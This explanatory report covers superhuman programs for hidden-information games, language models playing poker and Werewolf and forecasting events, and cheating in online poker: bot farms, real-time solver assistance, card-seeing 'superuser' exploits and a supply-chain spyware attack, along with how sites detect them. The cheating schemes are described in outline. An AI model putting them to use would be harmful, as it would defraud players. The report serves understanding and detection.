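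Obscuro then alternates between two tasks until its time runs out. It uses a form of CFR to approach an equilibrium in the small game it has built, and it extends the lines of play that look relevant. When it extends a line, one side follows its current strategy while the other also tries alternatives, so the program spends little time on positions that neither side would choose to reach. Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, estimates the value of each new position as if both players could see the whole board.

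Finally, Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and it picks at random only if its calculations suggest that doing so is safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability. This restriction helped more than any other search improvement Zhang and Sandholm tested individually. Obscuro scored 70% against a version that could choose among more moves, and 58% against a version that did not allow the "unfrozen" positions to change.

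The method has no guarantee, because a discarded position can still affect the right decision. Zhang and Sandholm rely on match results as evidence. Obscuro scored 85% over 1,000 games against the best earlier program and won 97 of 100 games against people with a wide range of ratings. The researchers left out another 17 games because of disconnections, early departures or opponents who were clearly losing on purpose.

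In August 2024, Obscuro beat the top-ranked fog-of-war chess player on chess.com by 16 games to 4. Two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 1% of the time. The match took two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight, much less time than Niemeijer had. Zhang and Sandholm presented Obscuro at ICLR in 2026 as the first superhuman program for the game.

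Even a perfect fog-of-war chess player would sometimes lose to a beginner. Obscuro occasionally loses in two moves as Black because it leaves its king open to a queen it cannot see. Always guarding against that attack would give up too much in games without it, so Zhang and Sandholm consider such losses part of good play, like a poker player's called bluffs.

### Generals.io and simple self-play

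In Generals.io, each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Armies grow over time and spread across the map, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Players see only their own squares and the squares next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play two-player Generals.io for seven days on four graphics processors. It trained only against its latest version, not against past versions or a league of exploiters, and used no search or human games. The only reward was for winning. Random players almost never find the enemy general, so training began with the two generals close together and gradually moved them apart.

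Two techniques that required little computation helped. Straka and colleagues trained only on the quarter of decisions whose results differed most from the program's predictions, because many positions were already decided. This halved the time each round of training took. For real matches, they used a running average of the network's settings over roughly the last thousand rounds. After the early rounds, the averaged network was on average about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one in direct games.

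The program played 1,147 rated games on the public site over two months and won 82.5% of them. It was first in all ten weekly rankings. Including some games after that period, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. It beat shimatetsu, the other highest-rated human, by 32 to 18.

The result against Mithraaaa is stronger. An opponent with an easily repeatable way to win would probably have done better over 256 games against a program that never changed. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, because a player only as good as shimatetsu would match or beat the program's score about 3% of the time.

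Straka and colleagues also looked for signs that the Generals.io network was tracking hidden information. AlphaStar's developers reported no direct measure of this. After the armies had met, the area of the map that one part of the network focused on most contained the hidden enemy general on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The general was in that area or a neighboring one on 79% of turns. This is good evidence that the network held information about where the general was likely to be, but the researchers did not test whether that part of the network affected its moves.

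### Larger games, cheaper programs

The table compares the four programs. None of them learned from human games, although Obscuro borrowed its evaluations from a chess engine.

| Program | Hidden information | Training | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | About 10^33 possible enemy arrangements | 1,024 specialised computing nodes for an estimated two to three months | Won 42 of 50 ranked matches |
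| Ataraxos | About 10^33 possible enemy arrangements | 16 graphics processors for a week, then 4 for four days | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Niemeijer |
| Obscuro | Usually up to 10^6 positions for one player, but up to 10^18 or more in the common-knowledge set | None for this game; it ran on a six-core desktop computer | 16–4 against the top-ranked player |
| Generals.io program | The enemy general and armies out of sight; no published count | Four graphics processors for seven days | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two highest-rated players |

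The clearest cost comparison is between DeepNash and Ataraxos, because both play Stratego. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos. The DeepNash estimate depends partly on one researcher's memory of how long training took, and neither figure includes development or failed experiments. Cheaper hardware explains only part of the saving, because Ataraxos also trained on about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

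These results are strong evidence that a large amount of hidden information no longer rules out superhuman play in a two-player game, even for a small university team. Programs have not steadily become larger and cheaper, though. Pluribus's strategy already took little compute in 2019, and no program has yet done in StarCraft what Ataraxos did in Stratego.

The methods have also become less specific to one game. Sokota and colleagues adapted their design to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The adapted design beat the best earlier programs' results in both games, though the researchers did not report matches against people. Obscuro's approach is harder to transfer because it needs a good way to evaluate positions and a list of possible positions short enough to store.

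All four programs still depend on knowing the rules exactly. Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces by training on simulated games that recorded what those pieces were, and Obscuro can rule out a position only because it knows every legal move. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about practical uses to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

The Generals.io team checked its simulator by replaying 10,000 ranked games. The owner and army on every square matched those in the game's own engine on every turn up to the final capture. The team left out games from two weekends when the site had added lookouts and tunnels to the map, because the simulator covered only the basic game.

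## General-purpose language models at games and at forecasting, 2025–2026

DeepStack can play only poker, and the version of Ataraxos that beat Pim Niemeijer can play only Stratego. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt either game from a written description and also work on problems that are not games. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested these models on poker, the bluffing game Werewolf and predicting real events. The models lost to a dedicated poker program, but forecasting systems built on them did about as well as the best human forecasters.

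### Poker between language models

The largest poker test ran on Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (*Game Arena*, 2026) had ten models play heads-up no-limit hold'em against each other, 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 in total, using duplicate cards as in the Libratus match. They split the hands into runs of 100 and gave each model a written record of the earlier hands in the run, including both players' cards, so that it could adjust to its opponent. They told the models to play an equilibrium strategy and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

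OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, winning 466 mbb/hand, with a 95% interval of about 400 to 540. GPT-5 mini did worst, losing 949 mbb/hand, more than the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand.

Play before the first public cards explains some of the losses. When its opponent raised, Google's Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of its big blinds and re-raised only 6% of the time, so it often gave up chips without contesting the pot. But playing more hands did not prevent losses. When acting first, GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands and GPT-5.2 with 92%, so most of the difference in their results probably came from the later rounds.

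Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) presents poker as a test of inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their style. The win rates do not distinguish those skills from making fewer gross mistakes, and they depend heavily on who else was playing. Grok 4, from xAI, came third with 271 mbb/hand but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from beating weak opponents heavily, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro but finished two places below it.

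Skill at chess, where nothing is hidden, did not carry over to poker. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating of the eleven models that played chess on the platform but came eighth of ten at poker. Claude Opus 4.5 came eighth at chess and fourth at poker.

Most other tests have been much smaller. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine chatbots in 2025, and TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* lists bluffing, position and basic maths as common weaknesses. Each model played about 3,800 hands, which gives a standard error of about 210 mbb/hand, using the standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand from the first section. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) gave each model only 100 hands against Slumbot, for a standard error of about 1,300 mbb/hand. Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model, did far better than GPT-5 in that test, but the result is more likely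 to be luck than skill.

### Against a near-equilibrium program

GTO Wizard AI, a program from the poker-study software company GTO Wizard, calculates a near-equilibrium strategy as it plays. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against it and used AIVAT to correct for luck. They call the program superhuman, but their evidence is a 2022 win over Slumbot, not a match against people.

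Their benchmark also improves on PokerBench, an earlier test with 11,000 solved situations. A model can choose well in handpicked situations and still play badly over a whole match.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against GTO Wizard AI, and then tested them with help from a library of advice written by experienced players on the team. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, picks out the advice that applies and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions. To do this, it tracks how much betting the hand can support. For example, a player who has paired the highest public card can typically bet in two of the last three rounds. The language model chooses among the remaining actions.

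The table shows losses to GTO Wizard AI, in mbb/hand. Results with expert rules come from Li and colleagues.

| Player | Loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | 80 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with expert rules | 87 | 64 |
| Expert rules, no language model | 132 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 28 |
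| Slumbot | 194 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 86 |
| Grok 4 | 600 | 151 |
| A player who always folds | 646 | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 | 256 |

The models have improved quickly. GPT-4, from 2023, lost twice as much as a player who always folds, and GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth as much as GPT-4. Grok 4, which placed third in Game Arena, did no better in this test than a player who always folds. The two tests used different instructions and numbers of chips, but Grok 4's results are a good reason not to treat a win over other language models as evidence of strong poker.

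The expert rules and GPT-5.5 each lost 132 mbb/hand on their own and 57 together. The difference from either is more than two standard errors, so the model did improve on the rules. Li and colleagues call the method solver-free, which is true only during play. The people who wrote the rules had studied equilibrium strategy for years, and their tables for the first betting round record how often to take each action with each hand.

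### Misread cards and predictable bets

Some errors are very basic. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 got its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands, usually by mistaking unsuited cards for suited ones or the reverse. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven and had made three fours, but its written reasoning described a king and a queen that had made nothing. A poker program that stores its cards as data cannot make this mistake.

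GPT-5.3 was also predictable. When its opponent raised before the first public cards, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so a re-raise revealed that it had a very strong hand. The language models generally seemed to pick the best action for the hand they held without accounting for the other hands they would play the same way, unlike the bettor in the first section, whose bluffs make the good bets profitable.

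The benchmark hardly penalises this fault, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. The losses in the table are therefore a poor guide to how exploitable the models are, and an opponent who studied a model's habits could probably win much more than GTO Wizard AI did.

### Does any language model match a strong player?

As of October 2026, no published test appears to show a general-purpose language model, playing without a solver, matching a current dedicated poker program. GPT-5.5 came closest, but even with expert rules it lost slightly more than 50 mbb/hand, which professionals consider a sizable margin. Its loss was smaller than Slumbot's, which suggests that it may have caught up with that older program, but no match between the two has been reported. Models released since the tests of April and May 2026 may do better.

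How language models compare with people is less clear. GPT-5.5's loss of 132 mbb/hand without the rules is close to the 147 that four specialists lost to Libratus. These similar losses don't show equal skill, because the opponents were different programs and the specialists spent 20 days looking for weaknesses. Nobody seems to have run a long match between a language model and strong professionals. The company dev.fun (2026), which runs contests between AI agents, announced a final between its best poker agents and the professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates for the end of June. No result seems to be available, and a win for the agents would not settle how language models compare with professionals, because entrants in the main contest could give their agents solvers.

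Language models are also slow and expensive players. GPT-5.4 averaged more than seven minutes and 38 cents a hand in the test by Provost and colleagues, while Pluribus took about 20 seconds.

### Werewolf and Diplomacy

Werewolf tests whether a model can lie and detect lies in conversation. In the Game Arena version, eight players receive secret roles: two werewolves, who know each other, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor can protect one player. Each day, the surviving players talk and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win if they expel both werewolves, and the werewolves win when they make up half of the survivors.

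A model's raw win rate depends partly on which roles it draws, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated how much each model contributed in each role. Over 31,472 games between eight models, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, about half a percentage point ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5 mini ranked last, about seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer. The researchers suggest both struggled to share what they knew without drawing suspicion.

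They also had to change the game's rules, which favored the villagers. When copies of Gemini 3 Pro filled all eight seats under the usual rules, the villagers won 73% of 500 games. The Seer could announce its role at once, and the Doctor could then protect it every night. Under the new rules, the Doctor could not protect the same player two nights in a row, tied votes removed nobody, and the speaking order rotated. The villagers' win rate fell to 57%.

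GPT-5 came first in an earlier 210-game test by the French startup Foaster, The Decoder reported. According to Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, each pair of the seven models played ten matches. Each model therefore played 60 games, too few to separate models of similar strength.

Neither test included people. The Diplomacy program DORA did well against copies of itself but poorly among players with other habits, so a model that deceives other language models may not deceive humans. No general-purpose model appears to have played Diplomacy in a league of people the way Cicero did.

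### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters face a different kind of uncertainty, because they estimate the probability of events that nobody can yet know, without a list of possible positions or the odds of a deal. Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition for people and AI systems. According to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, questions in the summer of 2026 included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not travelled on a particular ship.

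A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, an average of 0.21. Forecasts of 50% and 90% both average 0.25. Forecasters therefore do best on average by giving their honest estimate, whatever anyone else does. A poker player who similarly bet in proportion to the strength of each hand would lose.

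The honest forecast is not always the best way to finish first, though. In this example, someone who says 100% beats the honest forecaster seven times in ten. With hundreds of entrants, some of the top places will go to people or programs whose bold guesses happened to be right.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

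The winning entries were systems that startups build by putting a language model through a long research process, often with several models that investigate parts of a question and debate the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tried one from the company FutureSearch. The system read 16 websites in two minutes, and after five minutes it put the chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040 at 7%. Nobody can score that forecast until 2040, and the Cup results cover only questions that resolve within a season.

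These systems' main advantage is how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The systems still sometimes misapply probability, become overconfident or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

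### How strong is the forecasting evidence?

The Cup is weaker evidence than a long poker match. *Telling the Future* compares such tournaments to exhibition results, and the human entrants shared only $5,000. Forecasting questions are also less independent than poker hands. If a war raises the price of oil, a forecaster who expected the war may do well on several questions at once. In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang (2026) had leading models forecast a live football World Cup. The margins were narrow throughout, and the middle of the ranking changed repeatedly.

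A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence. It found no statistically significant difference between AI systems and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. Like Sandholm's "statistical tie" after the Claudico match, this does not prove that the two sides are equal. But it is consistent with the Cup results, and together they are good evidence that the best AI systems are now close to the best people on short-term questions.

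Profits from betting are harder to judge, because a list of the best returns will include lucky traders as well as skilled ones, and people who lose small stakes do not make the news. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Preseen itself finished outside the top five in the summer Cup.

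### When nobody reacts to the forecast

Forecasting answers part of the objection that games are poor proxies for real conflict, because the AI systems had no simulator of the world economy and no complete list of what could happen. But the question writers still fixed the possible answers and the resolution date. The systems also had no opponent hiding information from them or, on a question such as the price of oil, changing the outcome to defeat a particular forecaster.

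Prediction markets give forecasters a limited kind of opponent, because other traders can copy a good forecaster or bet against a bad one. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News, in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that he expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. If he is right, the easy profits of 2026 will disappear as other traders improve.

Persuasion also depends on how someone else responds. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in a preprint that AI out-persuaded expert humans. Cicero's suggestions, by contrast, had persuaded Diplomacy players only about half as often as human suggestions did. Persuading someone is still a different task from beating a rival who is trying to mislead you.

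Planning against an opponent requires conditional forecasts, such as how a rival will respond if one side makes a threat. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not be enough for a decision. If countries tend to make threats when war is already likely, a forecaster could accurately predict war after a threat without knowing whether the threat made it more likely.

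## Bots, solver help and stolen cards in real-money online poker, 2003–2026

Unlike the forecasting systems, online poker players face opponents who can profit by misleading them, and they bet their own money. Kit Chellel, who investigated poker bots for Bloomberg, estimates that poker sites earn about $3 billion a year and that players bet $100 billion or more. The sites set the rules but can't see who or what is making a player's decisions. Since the early 2000s, some players have used bots, solvers and spyware to take money from the others.

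### Early bots

Online poker grew quickly after 2003, when Chris Moneymaker, an accountant from Tennessee, won several million dollars at the World Series of Poker. A poker bot is a program that plays on a site in place of a person. Players had heard rumours of bots for years before one called WinHoldEm appeared. Coding Horror's *The Rise of the PokerBots* quotes a WIRED article that called WinHoldEm a serious problem for the industry, because customers came to compete against other humans.

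A bot can make money without playing near an equilibrium, as long as it beats the other players at its table by more than the site's fee. *Exploiting the sit-and-go*, by a bot builder at izbicki.me, illustrates this with small tournaments that charge a 10% fee. If each player pays $10 into the prize fund and $1 to the site, the average player gets back $10 for every $11 paid, so a player has to win 10% more than average to break even. The builder put a good player's profit at 10 to 15% after the fee, over thousands of games. He chose these tournaments because the other players made many mistakes that a program could exploit mechanically.

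In 2010, members of a poker forum noticed that a group of accounts on PokerStars had very similar playing statistics. The site closed the accounts and refunded players who had lost to them.

### Bot Farm Corporation

A group of mathematically talented students in Siberia started the best-documented bot business, which Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya (2024) call Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp, in *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*. The students were already making money from online games when they entered their program, "the brain", in the annual contest for poker programs in 2012 and 2013. It beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta.

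Chellel told Bloomberg that the best academic bots had been "a bit of a laughingstock" among top players. That is unfair to Polaris, though closer to the truth for no-limit programs. The contest is good evidence that the brain was one of the best programs of its time, but not that it was hard to exploit, since Lisý and Bowling found huge weaknesses in other entrants. Such weaknesses matter little to a bot farm, because ordinary opponents have no copy of the program to study.

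At first the students and a few friends ran the program themselves, day and night. Then they let partners open their own bot farms in exchange for a share of the winnings. The group kept adapting the program as the sites improved their defences, and eventually dropped the franchise and sold the software to anyone who wanted it. Chellel and colleagues met the founders in Yerevan, Armenia. In *Top Stories of 2024 #3*, a review of the year in poker, Chellel still calls Russia the "center of gravity" for poker bots, because it has many people with technical training and fewer opportunities for them than California.

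Chellel and colleagues describe the group's profits as significant. Chellel told Bloomberg that the bots let the group play thousands of games a day instead of a few hundred. The table shows how the number of games affects a player's results over a 30-day month. It assumes that the player wins 2 big blinds per 100 hands after the fee, less than half the margin that professionals consider sizable, at tables where the big blind is $1. It also assumes that results are independent, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands.

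| Player | Hands in a month | Average profit | Standard deviation | Chance of a losing month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who plays 500 hands a day | 15,000 | $300 | $1,225 | 40% |
| One bot that plays 2,000 hands a day | 60,000 | $1,200 | $2,449 | 31% |
| A farm of 100 such bots | 6,000,000 | $120,000 | $24,495 | Less than one in a million |

The human player has a small edge but could earn more in most ordinary jobs, and loses money in two months out of five. The bot farm has the same edge but makes a nearly certain profit. Each bot's results, viewed alone, still look like those of a mildly lucky player.

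### Solvers and real-time assistance

A solver is a program that computes a near-equilibrium strategy for a given poker situation. PioSolver, which went on sale in 2015, let ordinary players do this on a home computer. The user enters the public cards, the pot size, the players' remaining chips, a few bet sizes and the range of hands each player is likely to hold. The solver then lists how often to take each action with each hand, and how much each action earns on average.

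A solver's answer depends on the ranges the user enters. A player who overestimates how often an opponent bluffs will get a strategy that fits the entered ranges but not the opponent's actual ones. Later services, such as GTO Wizard, let players look up solutions online.

Poker sites generally let players study with a solver between games, but they ban real-time assistance (RTA), which is advice from software, charts or another person during a hand. Coinspeaker's *CoinPoker bane jogador RTA ‘LazyAss’ por golpe* describes automatic RTA, in which software reads the game and suggests a play, and manual RTA, in which the player types in the situation and gets an answer.

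A bot makes the decisions and carries them out, whereas a user of real-time assistance (RTA) is a real person who clicks the buttons but gets the decisions from somewhere else. A check that a person is present can therefore catch a bot but not an RTA user. RTA and study are also hard to tell apart, because a player who has memorised a solver's answer can legally use it at the table and will make the same play as someone reading it from a screen.

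### How sites detect them

Winning a lot is weak evidence of cheating. By the standard-error formula in the first section, a strong player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with the same standard deviation of 100, needs about 160,000 hands to be two standard errors above zero. That takes 320 days at 500 hands a day. Even then, the result shows only that the player is probably a winner, and honest players win too. Among 10,000 players who would break even in the long run, about 230 will be at least two standard errors above zero at any given time by luck.

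Sites therefore compare players' decisions with solver output, because each decision involves much less luck than the result of a hand. Suppose strong players choose the solver's preferred action in 70% of difficult situations, and players who copy a solver choose it in 95%. Over 100 difficult decisions, a strong player would match the solver about 70 times, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A player who matched it 95 times would be more than five standard deviations above that. A hundred decisions could then be better evidence of solver use than the results of 160,000 hands.

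A site that compares a player's actions with a solver's has to pick out the difficult decisions, because folding a seven and a two at the start of a hand matches the solver but isn't evidence of cheating. Solvers often mix two or three actions that earn the same, so measuring how much money each choice would lose makes more sense than counting exact matches. The site also needs to know how well honest players do, and they improve as more of them study with solvers.

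A record of the solver's use is stronger evidence. In November 2025 the site CoinPoker permanently banned a player for real-time assistance (RTA) after he complained on Reddit that it had unfairly confiscated $10,000. According to Coinspeaker, CoinPoker used GTO Wizard's Fair Play Check service and found that someone had run a simulation of the hand in progress each time the player used his extra thinking time. CoinPoker divided the money among 59 players, based on how many hands they had played against him and how much they had lost.

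One match between a hand and the solver's records could be a coincidence, or another player at the table might have looked up the hand. Repeated matches that coincide with one player's pauses are much harder to explain innocently. There are 2,598,960 possible sets of five public cards, so two strangers would rarely study the same set at the same moment. But this account comes from CoinPoker, which kept some of the evidence confidential. The method also works only if the solver's provider keeps records and cooperates.

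Other checks look at how a player uses the computer. Pokerati's *The Invisible War Between Algorithmic Security and Solver Bots* (2026) describes random video checks and software that looks for unnaturally straight or smooth mouse movements and for decisions that always take the same time. The article gives no accuracy figures for these methods. Specialist companies also sell detection systems. According to Card Player (2025), the professional poker player John Andress works in security for A5 Labs, a 200-person company whose software looks for bots and collusion.

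### What the sites' own figures show

Sites publish figures on how much cheating they catch, and outsiders can check few of them:

- MPN, a network of poker sites, locked the accounts of 1.88% of its active players in January 2016 and 2.01% in February. In MPN's *Show us your stats* (2019), it reported that its proactive detection ratio for bots was 100% in January.
- 888poker announced that it had recovered more than $350,000 in 2023 for players who had lost to bots, as iGaming Suppliers' *888poker recovers over $350,000 for players who lost to AI bots* reports.
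- In January 2026 the poker player Martin Zamani exposed a bot farm on social media. According to European Business Magazine, one operator banned 98 accounts within hours and gave $156,446 to the players affected.

A 100% detection ratio leaves out the bots that a site never found, because nobody can count them. Ban and refund figures are just as hard to interpret. A site that bans many accounts may have good detection or many cheats, and MPN itself argued that a fall in refunds can mean safer games.

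Players often notice bots before the sites act. MPN said player reports helped it catch a large group of bots in August 2018. According to Poker Academy, a WPT Global player who reported a long list of suspected bots received an "integrity reward" of about $3.85 for each, but no compensation for his losses.

Americas Cardroom faced a similar complaint about 368 accounts. Phil Nagy, its chief executive, replied that his security team had already reviewed all of them and cleared more than half, Pokerrrr reports. Moneymaker then offered $100,000 and a job to the first person whose bot could play 5,000 hands on the site without being caught. The offer tested how well the site could recognise automated play. Winnings alone would give almost no evidence of whether a player was a bot, because the standard error of a player's win rate after 5,000 hands is about 14 big blinds per 100 hands.

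### A claim that bots played most of the hands

In October 2026 a group called MTT Database Review claimed that bots had played more than 70% of the tournament hands at a recently launched site with mostly Asian customers. Shortgo, a small news site that does not name the poker room, reports that the group analysed about 3.78 million hands. These gave it about 24 million records, each covering one player's actions in one hand. The group published a list of nearly 11,500 accounts that it considered bots and estimated the total at about 12,000.

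The operator said it had banned 724 accounts, about 6% of the number on the list. It set aside several hundred thousand dollars for affected players and promised a full report. The operator counted accounts it had punished, while the group counted accounts it suspected, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. But if the list is mostly right, the operator had missed or left alone more than 90% of the bots.

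The group also ran its method on data from a large established site and found almost no matches. This is decent evidence that the method doesn't mistake ordinary players for bots, but weaker evidence about this site, where a different app or customers with different habits could make humans look more alike. The operator's server records could help settle the question, but outsiders can't see them. The 70% figure is a share of hands rather than customers, and bots play far more hands than people do.

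The claim is plausible, since bots can quickly fill a small site once they drive the human players away. So far, the only evidence for it is one group's analysis and one weak news report.

### Superusers before 2026

A superuser is a poker cheat who can see other players' hidden cards. The term dates from scandals at Absolute Poker and UltimateBet between 2005 and 2007, in which cheats saw the cards through the sites' own systems. In one Absolute Poker tournament, a player folded before the first public cards were dealt, when an opponent held a pair of kings. The runner-up asked the site for a record of his own hands and received a spreadsheet with every player's hidden cards and the internet addresses of people watching each game. The Register (2007) could not tell whether the spreadsheet was sent by accident or leaked by a whistleblower.

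GGPoker, a large international site, later banned a player for a similar scheme and confiscated $29,795. Card Player's *Online Poker Site GGPoker Outlines ‘Superuser’ Breach* reports that, after other players raised concerns, the company found unusual patterns of play and abnormal data from the player's copy of its software.

Other cheats attacked players' computers. In December 2005, a contractor wrote a poker-fee calculator that contained a virus that stole players' passwords, eWeek reports. In 2013, criminals got into the Finnish professional Jens Kyllönen's hotel room during a tournament and installed a program on his laptop that showed them his screen, according to EEJournal's *Hackers broke into poker pro’s hotel room to install ‘sharking’ malware*.

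In 2015 the security company ESET found a program called Odlanor hidden inside poker tools and file-sharing software. It took screenshots of the victim's cards and sent them to the attacker with the victim's player ID, so that the attacker could join the same table. Business Insider's *Hackers have found a way to seamlessly cheat at online poker* reported hundreds of victims.

### The MeshAgent case

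In October 2026 WIRED reported on a larger scheme of the same kind. It started with two programs, Jurojin and IntuitiveTables, which help professionals play many tables at once. The account of how the attack worked comes mainly from WolfSec, a security consultant who uses a pseudonym and advises high-stakes players. CzechCrunch's *Hacker tiše připravil hráče o miliony. Děsivě důmyslný podvod odhalila umělá inteligence* retells it in detail:

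1. The attacker broke into the system that sends out Jurojin's updates and added spyware to them.
2. The developer of IntuitiveTables had Jurojin on a work computer, which downloaded the spyware as an ordinary update.
3. Through that computer, the attacker added hidden code to IntuitiveTables just before the developer released a new version. The release carried the developer's valid digital signature, so antivirus programs did not react.
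4. On each user's computer, the altered program looked for the player's username and compared it with a list of targets, mostly regular players at high stakes.
5. If the name was on the list, the program secretly installed MeshAgent, a legitimate tool for controlling a computer remotely, which let the attacker see the screen. If not, it behaved normally.

WolfSec estimates that the altered software reached more than a thousand users. He says the same attacker tried a simpler version in 2022, which nobody pursued because it had not taken any money.

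The scheme came to light by accident after a professional whom WIRED calls Alex asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for help with his crashed poker database on 25 September 2026. Mediafax's *Un hacker a trișat la poker online* reports that Claude noticed MeshAgent, which had been on the computer since April. Claude used display errors left by screen sharing to identify 11 occasions when someone had captured the screen. Alex had been playing at Americas Cardroom each time, and the same opponent was at his table in ten of those sessions.

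This is strong evidence if the opponent was not usually at Alex's table. If he had been there in a third of all sessions, he would be present in at least 10 of 11 by chance only about once in 7,700 times. If he had been there in half of them, the chance would be about one in 170. High-stakes players often meet the same opponents, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often the two normally played together.

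Alex then looked up the opponent's public results and found win rates that seemed impossible over so many hands. He estimates that he lost about $30,000. WolfSec described the attack publicly on 29 September. Infobae's *Asistente de IA descubrió un programa espía que dejaba ver las cartas* (2026) reports that WIRED's sources estimate the attacker took between $1.5 million and $4 million, mostly at GGPoker and Americas Cardroom. These sources were close to the victims, and their estimate is a rough guess.

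Nobody has been charged. Engadget's *Hacker may have stolen millions in a malware attack* reports that WIRED knew the suspect's name but did not publish it, and that the suspect did not answer WIRED's questions.

### What seeing the cards is worth

If the allegation holds, the suspect won by seeing cards that were meant to be hidden. The bluffing model in the first section shows how much that can be worth. In that model, the bettor averages 75 chips by betting every unbeatable hand and bluffing with half of the worthless ones. If the caller can see the bettor's cards, the caller folds to every good bet and calls every bluff. An unbeatable hand then earns 100 and each bluff loses 100. Worthless hands lose 50 on average, and the bettor's overall average falls to 25.

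A bettor who realised the caller was seeing the cards could stop bluffing and average 50, but that is still 25 less than before. An equilibrium strategy doesn't protect the bettor, because its guarantee applies only when the caller can't see the cards.

Because a superuser sees the other players' cards, he can fold strong hands that are beaten and call with weak ones that are ahead, whereas a solver sometimes calls and loses. Other players had suspected this opponent of using a solver, CzechCrunch reports, and nobody thought of a hacker. At first his bet sizes and choice of hands had looked normal. A professional whom WIRED calls Mike became certain only in June 2026, during a two-hour match at the site ClubWPT Gold against an account with a different name. The opponent kept making the right decision when it should have been nearly impossible to know.

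Sites are well placed to detect players who can see their opponents' cards, because the sites know everyone's cards. An honest player can learn about an opponent's hand only from what is visible, such as the bets and the public cards, so in similar situations they should call bluffs about as often as bets made with good hands. Suppose a player faces 200 large bets in the last round, 70 of them bluffs, and calls 90% of the bluffs but only 10% of the good bets. If the player were calling half the time without seeing the opponents' cards, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be about 7 percentage points, so a difference of 80 points would be far too large to attribute to luck.

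### The sites' responses

The sites reacted very differently to the same suspect:

| Site | Response | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| CoinPoker | Investigated from 2025 and banned the account for its results and style of play, before anyone had found the spyware | More than $100,000 |
| ClubWPT Gold | Banned an account after the case became public | At least one player |
| GGPoker | Took no visible action on a player's report in early September; announced new rules on 15 October | None reported |
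| Americas Cardroom | Found no compromised games, but closed the suspect's account | None |

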